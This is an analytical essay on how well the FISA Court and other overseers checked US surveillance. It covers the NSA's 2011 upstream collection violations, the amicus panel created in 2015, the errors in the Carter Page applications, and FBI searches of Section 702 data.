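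Bates also found a violation of the Fourth Amendment. The court had already held that Section 702 collection needs no warrant, but the collection must still be reasonable, which a court judges by weighing the government's interest against the intrusion on privacy. The government stressed that protected messages were a tiny share of the total, but Bates answered that tens of thousands a year was "a very large number" in absolute terms. He reasoned that emails deserved much the same protection as personal papers, and that the NSA was collecting the protected messages only because they happened to travel with something else.

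His ruling covered bundles whose active user was not known to be a target. The government had 30 days to fix the rules or stop collecting those bundles. He approved the rest of the certifications, including a change that let the NSA search most of its Section 702 data for named Americans, which the old rules had effectively banned. The government had promised to leave upstream data out of these searches, but NSA analysts later broke that limit.

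Bates complained in a footnote to this opinion about a third "substantial misrepresentation", after those on phone and internet metadata. In the main text he wrote that the volume and nature of the collection were "fundamentally different from what the Court had been led to believe" and that earlier approvals had depended on the government's descriptions.

### The new rules

The government considered appealing but did not, according to *The NSA Documents, Part III* (Wittes and Chong, 2013). It submitted new minimization procedures on 31 October, and Bates approved them on 30 November.

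The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's second opinion describes the main changes. The NSA had to separate bundles whose active user was in the United States or at an unknown location. Only specially trained analysts could open these, and none could move to the general databases until an analyst had determined that it contained no wholly domestic message. Bundles that moved kept a mark showing their origin. Before using any message from a bundle, an analyst had to check whether it was domestic and whether it concerned a target, and record the answers if the message was used. The NSA could use an American's message that was unconnected to a target only to protect against an immediate threat to life. It also had to delete upstream data after two years by default, instead of five.

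These were substantial changes, but they applied after collection. The devices went on copying bundles as before.

That left several years of earlier data. Bates asked the government whether using it would be a crime, the same problem he had faced with the internet metadata in 2010. The government argued that the criminal ban did not apply. In April 2012, before he ruled, it told the court that the NSA had made a "corporate decision" to delete all the upstream data it could identify from before 31 October 2011. The NSA also told recipients of certain older reports not to use them without its permission. In another Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court opinion, in September 2012, Bates accepted these steps and found it unnecessary to settle the legal argument, so the court never decided whether the NSA had been allowed to collect the deleted data.

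### Did oversight work?

Wittes and Bateman are somewhat reassured because the government itself brought the problem to Bates, and they think the exchange that followed shows how robust the court's oversight is. ExposeFacts' *Institutional Lack of Candor* instead emphasizes that the unauthorized collection went on for more than three years before the court learned of it. The October opinion supports that figure, since the NSA was apparently already collecting transactions under the 2007 law that preceded Section 702.

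*Whoa Whoa Whoa Stop Dianne Feinstein Misstates the 2011 Violations* (emptywheel, 2013) is harsher, arguing that the NSA knew it was collecting bundles and did not tell the court. Some NSA staff must have known, because the devices were working as engineers had designed them to. But the released documents do not show whether those people also knew what the government had told the judges. The blog post also claims that the NSA corrected the problem only "under threat of criminal referral", which seems too strong. Bates repeatedly raised the criminal statute, but the released documents do not show him threatening to refer anyone for prosecution.

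Wittes and Bateman are persuasive about the months after 2 May. Bates noticed that the study had skipped nine-tenths of its sample, got the NSA to check the rest within days, and refused to approve the rules until they changed. The court's record before 2 May is much less impressive. Judges had repeatedly approved the collection without learning what a transaction was, and the public documents give no indication that a question from the court prompted the NSA to explain it to the lawyers in April. If the agency had stayed silent, the court would probably have renewed the program again.

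Bates could get answers partly because the government needed his approval. The timeline in emptywheel's *The Reclassification of Details on the 2011 Upstream Fight* (2017) shows that members of Congress who wanted similar information had less success. On 14 July 2011, the date of the NSA's sample, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether it was possible to estimate how many people in the United States had had their communications reviewed under the law. Clapper refused on 26 July to give any numbers, but three weeks later the government sent Bates the results of the sample. Those results would not have fully answered the senators, because counting people is harder than counting messages.

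## Outside advisers and late reports by the NSA, 2013 to 2018

Until June 2013 the public knew almost nothing about the programs that Walton and Bates had struggled with. That month newspapers began publishing classified documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and that surveillance under Section 702 was much broader than most people had assumed.

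### What the leak added

The FISA Court's judges learned little from Snowden about the violations described so far, because they had known about the alert list since 2009 and about the upstream bundles since 2011. But the public learned how the court had interpreted the law, above all that the judges considered everybody's phone records "relevant" to terrorism investigations. Few outsiders would have guessed this from the statute, and no opposing lawyer had argued against it in the court.

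From 1979 until the leak, only six decisions of the FISA Court and its appeals court, the Court of Review, became public. The government released 27 more in the two years after the leak, 15 of them from cases decided before it, according to Faiza Patel and Raya Koreh's *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021).

The leak also made it possible to sue, because a plaintiff normally had to prove that the NSA had their records, and hardly anyone could do that before 2013. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York, after hearing both sides, held that the statute did not authorize the bulk collection of phone records that FISA Court judges had been approving for nine years.

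But a system of supervision can't rely on leaks, so Congress considered giving the government an opponent, or something close to one, in the FISA Court itself.

### Why Congress chose advisers over an opponent

The most ambitious bills would have created a special advocate, a permanent office whose lawyers would argue against the government. Depending on the bill, the advocate could have joined cases without an invitation, demanded documents, asked the court to reconsider old orders, and appealed.

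Lawyers at the Congressional Research Service warned in March 2014 that parts of this might be unconstitutional. Federal courts decide disputes between parties with something at stake, so an advocate without a client might have no right to appeal. Other scholars disagreed.

Bates, who by then ran the federal courts' administrative office, wrote to Congress in January 2014 that the proposals were unnecessary and would do harm. Lawyers who appear before a judge without an opponent have a heightened duty of candor and must disclose even facts that hurt their own case. Bates feared that agencies would tell the court less if an independent adversary would also receive the information. Attorney General Griffin Bell had made a similar argument when Congress was debating FISA in 1978.

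This is a strange argument from Bates, who had complained about repeated misrepresentations to judges who heard only from the government. Not all his colleagues agreed with him. James Carr, who sat on the FISA Court from 2002 to 2008, thought that someone arguing against the government would have helped in several cases in those years.

Experience since then has not borne out the fear, but it is only a partial test, because the outside lawyers at the court have much weaker powers than the advocate Bates opposed. James Baker, the FBI's general counsel from 2014 to 2017, and Robert Litt, who held the same post at ODNI, told Simon Chin that they saw no harm to intelligence work from these lawyers (*Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, 2021).

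Congress chose those weaker powers in the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015. The act ended the bulk collection of phone records, required the government to review significant opinions for release, and set up a panel of amici, outside advisers whom judges could consult.

### What an amicus may do

The presiding judges of the FISA Court and the Court of Review choose at least five people for the panel. Candidates need expertise in privacy and civil liberties, intelligence collection, communications technology or another field that might help the judges, and must be eligible for access to classified information. Three of the first five were former Justice Department lawyers. One amicus told Chin that the judges had few other candidates because they had 180 days to find people with high clearances who knew FISA but no longer worked for the government.

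The courts added three technical experts in October 2018. Ana Antón is a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Ben Johnson used to work for the NSA, and Robert Lee had given evidence for the government in a lawsuit over NSA surveillance.

If a judge thinks a case "presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law", the judge must appoint a panel member or find that an appointment is "not appropriate". In any other case, the judge may appoint anyone who seems useful, including a technical expert from outside the panel.

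Judge Dennis Saylor showed how much discretion this leaves judges in the court's first decision under the act. Congress had let the old phone-records law expire a day or two before passing the new one, and the government wanted to continue bulk collection for a 180-day transition. Saylor conceded that the legal question was significant and probably novel, but he found an amicus "not appropriate" because he thought the answer was obvious. He suggested in a footnote that expense or delay could also be a reason. Patel and Koreh object that he confused "inappropriate" with "unnecessary", and they are right. Congress had made novelty and significance the test, not difficulty, and a judge who has heard only one side cannot easily know that the other has no good argument.

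Once appointed, an amicus sees the applications, certifications and earlier opinions that the court considers relevant. The government can withhold privileged material and controls access to classified information. Amy Jeffress, the amicus in the 2015 review of Section 702, wanted to argue that the FBI's minimization procedures differed from a 2011 version the court had approved. She could not obtain the 2011 version, so she did not know whether the wording had changed. At least once, the court has also refused to let an amicus consult another member of the panel.

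Amici cannot start an inquiry. They do not receive applications as they come in or a list of pending cases, so they take part only when the court calls them. They can suggest questions for the judge to ask the government, but they have no power to search an agency's computers or interview its analysts. They are not parties to the case and cannot appeal. John Cline, a defense lawyer on the original panel, told Chin that neither amici nor the court could check individual applications for false statements or omissions, because they do not know the underlying facts. Cline resigned in December 2017 after two years on the panel without a case.

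### How often judges use them

Chin collected the appointment figures below from the annual reports on the two courts. From 2017 on, the reports also give the number of times the government withdrew or changed an application after learning that the court was considering appointing an amicus.

| Year | Amicus appointments | Applications to the FISA Court | Withdrawn or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4 | 1,010 | not reported |
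| 2016 | 1 | 1,752 | not reported |
| 2017 | 0 | 1,614 | 3 |
| 2018 | 9 | 1,318 | 1 |
| 2019 | 2 | 1,010 | 2 |
| 2020 | 3 | 579 | 1 |

The courts count a separate appointment for each person in each matter, which exaggerates the jump in 2018. Eight of that year's nine appointments came from two disputes that went through both courts. But most applications concern one target and raise no new legal question, so one should expect an amicus in only a small share of them.

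An amicus whom Chin interviewed suggested several possible reasons why the government withdrew or changed the seven applications. The government may have feared losing the argument or preferred not to show an outsider the facts. It may also have found another way to get the information, in which case the prospect of an amicus would not have protected anyone's privacy.

Chin contacted all seven lawyers who had served on the panel and others whom judges had appointed for particular cases. He interviewed six current and former amici, two former FISA judges and three former senior government lawyers. The amici reported that judges had grown friendlier and that working conditions had improved. In the early days Jeffress could read classified papers only in a Justice Department conference room that closed at five; amici now have their own offices at the courthouse. The amici disagreed about their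 role. Two thought they should give the judge their honest view of the law, as a law clerk would, while two others saw themselves as representing the public's privacy against the government. Chin concluded that amici had not disrupted intelligence work but had probably changed few outcomes. He proposed a permanent special advocate who would also audit surveillance that the court had already approved.

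Patel and Koreh reviewed declassified opinions and briefs and found that judges had not appointed an amicus in every important case. They describe three major decisions made without one, including Saylor's. In the 13 cases that did have an amicus, judges usually accepted the government's position anyway, and demanded changes only when there was overwhelming evidence of violations.

This test is somewhat harsh, since an amicus can improve a decision without changing who wins, and the public has the briefs from only six of the 13 cases. The paper also openly takes the reformers' perspective. But it observes that the judges gave little weight to the privacy risks amici described until somebody produced evidence of abuse. The government normally holds that evidence, so even a very good amicus depends on the government's reports of its own violations. The NSA's reports between 2015 and 2018 show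 how much this dependence limited amici.

### Data the NSA should have deleted

The NSA must delete, or "purge", some of the data it collects, for example because the surveillance turned out to be unauthorized. It must delete other data when a time limit runs out. On 13 July 2015 the government notified the FISA Court that two of the NSA's "mission management systems", whose names are blacked out, still held data of both kinds. Judge Thomas Hogan held a hearing on 8 October, and six days later he ordered the government to explain itself in writing. He approved the year's Section 702 package on 6 November.

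Retained data was a sensitive subject because Bates had held in 2010 that using the results of unauthorized surveillance could be a crime, and in 2012 the NSA had avoided a ruling on its old upstream data by promising to delete it. A promise to delete data accomplishes much less if copies survive in systems that the deletion process does not reach.

By then the NSA had introduced a procedure for verifying what it told courts and Congress. emptywheel's *NSA Failed to Fully Inform FISC Even After It Started Fact Checking* (2016) reasonably asks how such checks could increase confidence if they kept missing unlawfully collected data. The blog also raises the possibility that employees were hiding data from the purge. That is speculation, and the NSA may simply have overlooked the data because it has so many databases. In 2009 its reviewers found one that its own compliance office did not know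 about.

This failure is a fair test of the amicus system because the court had an amicus at the time. It appointed Jeffress on 13 August, a month after the notice. A crucial part of her brief concerned the wording of the FBI's rules, the kind of legal question judges usually give to amici. She could not have discovered the purge problem, because that required looking inside the databases, but if Hogan had asked for her help with it, she could have suggested that the NSA check its other systems for the same fault.

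### Forbidden searches

The next disclosure concerned a rule that barred NSA analysts from searching upstream data for a known American by name, email address or any other identifier. The court had relied on this rule when it approved upstream collection in 2011.

The agency's inspector general and its compliance office both found analysts breaking the rule. The inspector general's study covered only the first three months of 2015, some of the systems that held upstream data, and the identifiers of Americans who were surveillance targets under other parts of FISA. It still found improper searches, though the government has blacked out how many. The compliance office checked later months in 2015 and 2016 and found more. Preliminary results suggested that the problem was widespread in every period reviewed.

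In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017), Judge Rosemary Collyer, who was handling that year's renewal, gives a detailed chronology. She held a hearing on 4 October 2016, partly about compliance, at which the government did not mention these reviews. It told the court about the searches on 24 October, two days before her deadline for a decision, and gave written notice on 26 October. At another hearing that day, she blamed the government's failure to mention the reviews on 4 October on an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA, and called the searches "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue".

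The court already knew about some such searches, but not how often they happened. Collyer extended her deadline to the end of January because she could not tell whether the rules would work in practice. In January the NSA said human error was the main cause, and conceded that the design of its tools had contributed. Some tools searched several databases at once and included upstream data unless the analyst remembered to exclude it. Collyer thought requiring analysts to opt in would have been better.

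The reviews also left out every search tool that was not connected to the NSA's system for auditing queries, so nobody could say how many improper searches analysts had made with those tools. In late January the NSA was still looking for such tools. The government asked for an extension to 26 May, and Collyer gave it until 28 April. By mid-March, almost five months after the first disclosure, the agency had nearly finished listing the systems that stored upstream data and the tools that could search it. On 7 April the government reported that the NSA had mislabeled some upstream messages as coming from internet companies. Analysts were allowed to search data from those companies for Americans, so they had probably searched the mislabeled messages.

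The government's public summary, *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications*, describes the searches as "inadvertent". That is plausible for many of them because the search tools were badly designed, but the design doesn't excuse the failure to mention two internal reviews at a hearing about compliance.

Collyer had no amicus. An amicus could not have found the searches, but might have asked on 4 October whether anybody at the NSA had checked that analysts were obeying the 2011 ban. Any officials in the room who knew about the reviews would then have had to disclose them or lie to a judge.

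An amicus would have been more useful after the disclosure, when there was time. The review lasted seven months, and Baker told Chin that adding 30 days for an amicus to a Section 702 review would do no substantial harm. emptywheel points out that even a lawyer could have suggested bringing in a technical expert, and accuses Collyer of breaking the law by not considering an appointment. The accusation goes a bit far, because the duty applies only if a case is novel or significant "in the opinion of the court". A judge who thinks a case is neither does not have to explain why there is no amicus. But it is hard to see how Collyer could have thought that this case was neither.

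### The end of "about" collection

On 30 March 2017 the government proposed going further than better training by ending the NSA's collection of "about" communications, which mention a target's selector but are not to or from the target. The NSA could now collect upstream only messages to or from a target, and a bundle of messages only if the target was the person using the account. Anything else it had collected upstream after 17 March was unauthorized, and the agency had to destroy such material when it identified it and report it to the court as a violation.

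The NSA would also destroy the older upstream data, which it expected to take up to a year, but it could keep intelligence reports, transcripts and some other records based on that data. The government offered all of this without an order from Collyer, while she was withholding her approval, and it went further than anything Bates had obtained in 2011.

The government also asked to lift the ban on searching upstream data for Americans, and Collyer agreed on 26 April. She reasoned that the NSA would no longer collect the bundles that had worried the court most. Analysts could now lawfully make the kind of search they had been making in breach of the rules, though on a narrower set of data. Patel and Koreh note that a bundle can still include purely domestic messages, and argue that the change plainly called for an amicus. Collyer's reasoning seems defensible to the extent that every message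 in the remaining bundles has a target as one of its parties. But the change raised a new constitutional question, and she heard only the government on it.

emptywheel's *The Problems with Rosemary Collyer's Shitty Upstream 702 Opinion* comes from a writer who says she thinks better of the court than most civil libertarians do. Her complaints include the absence of an amicus, the loose definition of key terms and the lack of any consequences for the NSA. The last of these is a little harsh, since the agency lost a form of collection and most of its older upstream data. But the new search permission did reward it to some extent.

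Collyer deserves more credit on definitions. The government had promised to destroy old data in the NSA's "institutionally managed repositories" without saying what those were. If an analyst's private folder did not count as one, the NSA could have kept whatever was in it. Collyer noticed this and gave the government until 2 June to describe any data it intended to keep on the ground that it was outside those repositories. An attentive judge can catch an undefined term without help, but Collyer had no comparable way to catch a search tool that the NSA had left off its list.

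### The deleted call records

The last of these failures arose in the program that replaced bulk collection of phone records. Under the USA FREEDOM Act, the phone companies keep the records. The NSA first needs a judge to agree that there is reasonable articulable suspicion about a particular phone number or similar identifier. The companies then hand over the records of calls involving it. Next, the NSA uses those records and its own databases to list the numbers that have been in direct contact with the first, and the companies supply those numbers' records too. Collection stops at this second step, one step earlier than before.

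Hogan approved the first application on 30 November 2015, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court issued his reasons on 31 December. He considered appointing an amicus on whether the NSA could keep records that might be evidence of a crime, but decided he did not need one. Patel and Koreh criticize him for not considering an amicus on two other questions. One was the meaning of "specific selection term", the phrase in the act meant to prevent bulk collection. The other was how far the NSA could reach beyond the original number. Nobody asked how the agency would compile its second list, a step that an expert they quote calls "effectively a black box under NSA's control".

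In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every call record it had received under the program since 2015. The phone companies had been sending it some records it had no right to have, and it could not reliably separate them from the rest. The agency said its own analysts had noticed irregularities in the data some months earlier. By then the program had been running for more than two years. The NSA said it had fixed the root cause, but the problems continued. It suspended the program in 2019, and the legal authority for it expired in March 2020.

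This failure is only weakly connected to Hogan's decision not to appoint an amicus. A lawyer might have asked good questions about the second list, but the faulty records came from the companies. Finding them required comparing what the companies had sent with what the court had authorized. A technical expert could have recommended automatic checks of that kind at the outset, and the law already allowed Hogan to appoint such an expert. The courts did not put technical experts on the panel until four months after the NSA's announcement.

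### A company with its own facts, and new limits on amici

The record since 2018 is mixed. Amici helped win a change in how the FBI records its searches during the 2018 Section 702 review, but the court appointed none for the 2019 review. Chin's interviewees expected more appointments after James Boasberg succeeded Collyer as presiding judge in January 2020. The Senate voted by a large majority that year to give amici a bigger role, but the bill did not become law.

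The government's clearest defeat was against the unnamed company that objected to an order in 2022. Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to assist with Section 702 surveillance, and the company argued that it did not fit that definition for the service in question. The FISA Court agreed, and in 2023 the Court of Review did too. Unlike any amicus, the company knew how its own service worked, so it could contest the government's description of it. It was also a party to the case and could have appealed if it had lost.

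In April 2024, Congress expanded the definition in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act to cover other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Critics feared that the government could demand help from almost any business with a router. The Justice Department assured Congress that it would use the new wording only for the type of company in the dispute, but Congress did not write that limit into the statute.

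The same act both strengthened and weakened the role of amici. The court must now appoint one for the yearly Section 702 review unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or would probably cause undue delay. That rule would have made it harder for Collyer to say nothing about whether to appoint one. But Congress also told the court to prefer amici who know both intelligence collection and privacy law, which favors former government lawyers, and restricted amici to the issues that the court identifies. Two of the amici whom Chin interviewed had felt free to raise points that the judge had not asked about. In November 2026 Congress was still debating whether to revive Section 702, and it could restore that freedom if it did.

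## Errors in the Carter Page applications, 2016 to 2021

While John Cline was waiting for a case as an amicus, four FISA Court judges in turn approved surveillance of Carter Page, an American who had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The applications contained 17 significant errors and omissions. The judges would have needed no technical training to understand these errors, since they concerned what Page had done and how far the FBI could trust his accusers. But the facts that would have corrected them were in files the judges did not have.

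### How the FBI built its case

On 31 July 2016 the FBI began investigating whether people in Trump's campaign were working with the Russian government to influence the election. In August its agents discussed monitoring Page, but government lawyers wanted more evidence that he was a Russian agent. On 19 September the agents received reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's ties to Russia. Two days later the FBI told the Justice Department that it was ready to apply.

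According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019), the FBI relied entirely on Steele for the claim that Page was coordinating with Russia on the election. Steele had no first-hand knowledge of what he reported and depended on one main source, who gathered information from a network of other people. FBI agents gave Steele's material to a Justice Department lawyer, who drafted the application. An allegation could easily pass through five people before a judge read it.

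The court approved the first application in October 2016 and renewals in January, April and June 2017, which allowed the FBI to surveil Page for about 11 months.

### The Woods procedures

The FBI already had a formal check on the accuracy of its applications. In November 2000 the court had complained about errors in 75 terrorism applications, and the FBI responded in 2001 with the Woods procedures. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) explains how they work. The agent in charge of the case fills a "Woods file" with supporting documents for every factual claim in the application. The agent and a supervisor each sign a form stating that they have checked every claim against the file. For a renewal, the agent must check the old claims again as well as the new ones.

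At the time, an official at FBI headquarters swore to the court that the application was true. This official usually did not know the case in depth and relied on the signed form.

This method is weak because it checks only what the application says. Suppose an agent writes that a man met a Russian official in Moscow. The agent must file a document that reports the meeting. But if the man denied the meeting in a recorded conversation and the application omits the denial, the method has no statement about it to check, and the agent can still sign the form honestly. The court's rules and FBI policy required applications to include all material facts, but the Woods procedures did not check for omissions.

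"Verified" also had a narrow meaning for claims from informants. The agent had to show that the application correctly repeated what the informant had told the FBI, but did not have to find a second source for it. A false story could therefore pass if the agent copied it accurately. The application described the informant's record to help the judge decide how much to believe, and the FBI agent who dealt with the informant had to approve that description.

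### What the agents left out

Page was an approved "operational contact" for another US government agency from 2008 to 2013, and he had told it about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. An employee of that agency thought he had been candid. The FBI learned about the relationship in August 2016 but left it out of all four applications, while citing Page's contacts with one of those officers as evidence against him.

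In late September, the Justice Department lawyer drafting the first application asked the FBI's case agent whether Page had ever had a relationship with the other agency. The agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope", and placed it in Page's years in Moscow, from 2004 to 2007. The Woods procedures required a search for any past relationship between the target and the FBI, but that search would not have revealed a relationship with a different agency. An FBI lawyer also altered an email from the agency so that it said Page was not a source, according to Georgetown Law's summary of a court order from 5 December 2019.

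The second omission concerned Steele's main source, who contradicted Steele on several critical points in a January 2017 FBI interview. The agents did not tell the Justice Department, and the FBI went on using Steele's reports in the renewals. Even a conscientious agent following the Woods procedures could have missed this problem, because Steele had in fact reported the allegations.

The procedures should have caught some of the other errors. The FBI told the court that Steele's earlier information had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". Steele's FBI contact said he would not have approved that description, because most of the information was uncorroborated and none of it had been used in a criminal case. The agents had not asked him, although the procedures required it.

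Extra layers of review did not help much. More senior officials read the first Page application than read a typical one, and one of them, Stuart Evans, kept asking whether Steele's work was politically motivated. His questions led to a footnote about who might have wanted the research, but all the reviewers relied on what the FBI agents had supplied. Margulies (2021), in *Searching for Accountability Under FISA*, describes the case as regulatory capture, in which the FBI uses its superior information and personal relationships to prevail over the Justice Department lawyers who should restrain it. That fits the Department's decision to go ahead despite Evans's doubts, but it fits the first omission less well, because the lawyer did not simply defer to the FBI but asked and got a wrong answer.

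In *DOJ OIG FISA Report*, his Senate testimony as the Justice Department's inspector general, Horowitz (2019) counted seven significant errors and omissions in the first application and 17 by the last. He found no evidence of intentional misconduct by the agents who helped prepare the applications or checked the facts, but he had not received satisfactory explanations for the errors. His finding about intent did not cover the lawyer who altered the email. The errors made the evidence against Page look stronger than it was, and random carelessness would not usually have such a consistent effect. Agents who already believed their theory may have paid less attention to facts that contradicted it. The Justice Department later conceded that at least two of the four applications had not established probable cause.

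### The court's order and Kris's advice

The government notified the court of misstatements in the Page applications before the inspector general published his report. On 17 December 2019, about a week after publication, the court issued a public order requiring the government to explain how it would ensure that FBI applications "accurately and completely" reflected the material facts the FBI had. The court's *Misc. 19-02 Scheduling Order* (FISC 2020) records that the government replied on 10 January 2020 with a list of measures that included new forms, training and audits.

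The court appointed David Kris, a former Justice Department official, as amicus to assess the plan. Two Republican members of Congress, Jim Jordan and Mark Meadows, objected because Kris had defended the FBI's decisions in the Russia investigation, as The Washington Times (2020) reported. On 15 January, however, Kris told the court that the FBI's measures were insufficient and proposed more.

The government accepted several of Kris's ideas, and the Department of Justice said in a May 2020 filing that its reforms adopted many of his recommendations. FBI leaders would give staff a consistent message about compliance, and agents working on a case, rather than the official at headquarters, would swear to the application. The FBI made the second change in July 2021. Reviewing the procedures was a task well suited to an amicus, since an experienced lawyer can find weaknesses in a procedure without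 seeing the case files.

In March 2020 James Boasberg, the presiding judge, went further by addressing omissions directly. He required both the FBI official swearing to an application and the Justice Department lawyer to attest that, to the best of their knowledge, the application included any information that might reasonably cast doubt on it. Mary McCord, a former head of the National Security Division, expected people to take this personal promise very seriously. Andrew McCabe, a former deputy director of the FBI, thought another signature would put more stress on overworked agents without changing how they judged new evidence. He wanted Justice Department lawyers to help more in assessing the facts during an investigation. McCabe's point seems right for an agent who doesn't notice that a fact matters, because that agent can sign in good faith.

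### Twenty-nine more applications

The Page case could have been exceptional, so in December 2019 the inspector general began a wider audit. His staff visited eight FBI field offices of different sizes, which had submitted more than 700 applications to monitor Americans between October 2014 and September 2019. They selected 29 of these applications, with roughly the same mix of terrorism and counterintelligence cases as the full set. The sample was not random, so nobody can use it to estimate an error rate for all FBI applications.

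*Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reported the first results in March 2020. The FBI could not find the original Woods file for four of the applications, and in three of those cases did not know whether one had ever existed. The auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported claims in all 25 others, with an average of about 20 per application. They compared each application only with its Woods file and did not judge whether the errors were serious enough to matter.

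The court ordered the government to assess how serious the errors were. FBI lawyers in the field offices went back through the applications with access to all the FBI's records, and the Justice Department decided what to report. By October 2020 it had told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. The 2021 audit report gives this breakdown:

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Material | 4 |
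| Differs from the source document | 93 |
| Wrong date | 42 |
| Typographical error | 38 |
| No supporting document found anywhere | 17 |
| Information attributed to the wrong source | 15 |

The auditors counted another 209 claims, by coincidence the same number, that the Woods file did not adequately support but for which the FBI later found support elsewhere.

The National Security Division decides whether an error is "material", meaning that it could influence the judge's decision on probable cause. In one of the four material errors, the FBI told the court that a target had expressed support for an organization but omitted evidence indicating that the target meant to provoke law enforcement with the remarks. The Justice Department's non-material category was broad enough to include an application's claim that a target had returned from a country of counterintelligence concern, when the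 supporting document said the target was coming back from a different continent.

### Two readings of the same numbers

The Justice Department concluded that none of the 209 errors had undermined probable cause. The FBI stressed that reviewers had flagged only 64 of the roughly 2,651 factual claims in the first 14 applications, or 2.4 percent, and judged one material. In a later press statement, the FBI gave misspelled words and slightly wrong dates as examples of the non-material errors. The department's Office of the Inspector General objected that 124 of the 201 non-material errors known by then were of other kinds.

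The Justice Department had to tell the court whether its approvals were still valid, so it counted errors per claim and looked for ones that might have changed a judge's mind. The inspector general wanted to know whether the process for checking claims worked. Even a trivial error was informative about that, because an agent and a supervisor had both signed a form saying they had checked the claim.

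Outside experts also disagreed about how worrying the first results were when the website Just Security asked them in 2020, before the Justice Department had reported its counts. Liza Goitein of the Brennan Center saw "no silver linings" and thought the court could no longer trust such applications. McCabe, who had supported the first Page application, argued that a document missing from a Woods file is much less serious than a false statement to a judge. He was right to distinguish the two, and the FBI eventually found support for many of the claims, but it also had to report more than 200 errors.

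Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute counted eight Woods failures in the first Page application and 16 in the last, fewer than the audit's average of about 20. The Page applications would have looked better than average by this measure, even though the Justice Department later admitted that some lacked probable cause. Their worst faults were omissions, which the audit did not look for. A low number of material errors among the claims in the 29 audited applications is therefore only weak evidence that they were sound.

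### Why earlier reviews had not raised the alarm

The FBI and the Justice Department had been reviewing some applications themselves for years. Horowitz examined 34 of their reports, covering 42 applications from the same offices and period. The reviewers had listed about 390 problems and called none of them material. The field offices had known in advance which applications would be checked, so they had time to gather missing documents.

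The FBI's own field lawyers found about 250 of these problems in their reviews, but they had to report an error only if they thought it might be material. The National Security Division, which was supposed to decide whether errors were material, had not formally received the results of these reviews. An error that a field lawyer wrongly dismissed could easily go unreported to the division. During the audit, one field office called an omission "subjective" and "not material to probable cause", but the division later judged it material.

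The FBI's next reports to the court had a similar problem with wording. After the auditors found that Woods files were missing, the FBI checked its files for more than 7,000 applications. In November 2020 the government told the court that the FBI had "accounted for" all of them. This included files that field offices had just reassembled, and the government did not say how many. A judge reading "accounted for" could reasonably have assumed that the files had been there all along. The auditors went through hundreds of field office documents and found at least 183 files that had been missing or incomplete, including the four from their sample.

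### What the inspector general could do

Unlike the court, the inspector general had access to the FBI's files and the people who had written them. For the Page review, his staff examined more than a million documents and conducted over 170 interviews. They could compare an application with everything in the FBI's possession, ask an agent why a fact was missing, and choose what to examine next. The judges had no obvious reason to ask about Page's relationship with another agency, because the applications did not mention it.

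An inspector general's review has limits. Two witnesses refused interviews, and the inspector general could not compel them to testify. He also had no authority to assess other agencies' actions. He published his findings more than two years after the surveillance of Page had ended, and the pandemic kept his auditors from examining renewals in depth, although the renewals were the worst of the Page applications. The office can also examine only a few subjects at a time, though it returned to FBI surveillance in 2025 with a report on searches.

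Writing for the Cato Institute, Sanchez proposed making such investigations routine for a small, representative sample of applications about Americans. Reviewers would read the whole case file and the correspondence, looking for facts that agents had left out. Even if they checked only a few cases, every agent would know that somebody might later ask about an omission. The National Security Division began similar reviews in May 2020 and covered 42 applications in the six months to February 2021. Its officials called the reviews useful but time-consuming. Unlike the inspector general, the division was checking applications that its own lawyers had drafted.

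## FBI searches for Americans' messages, 2018 to 2023

The FBI needed a judge's approval to surveil Carter Page, but its staff normally need none to search messages that the government has already collected under Section 702, even when they are looking for an American's messages. Between 2018 and 2022, FISA Court judges learned that FBI staff had run hundreds of thousands of searches without a proper reason. Until the court intervened, the FBI's systems did not record whether a search concerned an American, so the FBI could not say how many did.

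### What an FBI employee may search for

The FBI receives only part of what the government collects under Section 702: the messages of targets who are relevant to a full national security investigation. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), which recounts the history of the searches, reports that these were about 3.67 percent of all targets in 2024. Critics call searches of this data for Americans' messages "backdoor searches" because the government collects and searches the messages without a warrant. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) also uses the term.

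A query works much like an internet search, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review explained in *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018*. An employee types in a name, phone number or email address, and the system returns the stored messages that match. FBI staff mostly used a system for surveillance data, but until 2023 they could also use the Data Integration and Visualization System (DIVS), which searched many FBI databases at once. Both systems included Section 702 data unless the employee excluded it. The designers chose this default so that nobody would miss a warning of an attack, but it also meant an agent could search intercepted messages by accident.

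Each search had to be "reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence information" or, until 2024, evidence of a crime. In a search for foreign intelligence, the employee must actually be looking for such information, must know specific facts suggesting that the search will find it, and must word the search to return little else. If an agent learns that an engineer has been emailing a foreign officer under surveillance, the agent may search for the engineer's email address, but not for everyone at the engineer's company merely because one of them might be a spy.

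The National Security Division's audits found no significant problems in the first years of Section 702, but the division noticed a rise in improper searches from about 2016. The early audits are only weak evidence that FBI staff were following the rules, because staff did not have to record why they had searched for an American, which made the searches hard to audit.

### A log of everything

In January 2018 Congress told the intelligence agencies to keep a record of "each United States person query term" they used. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center proposed rules under which their staff would record these terms and a reason for each search. The FBI logged the term and the employee's name for every search, but not whether the term belonged to an American. It proposed to continue this practice, arguing that it already had the record Congress wanted because a log of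 all searches includes the ones about Americans.

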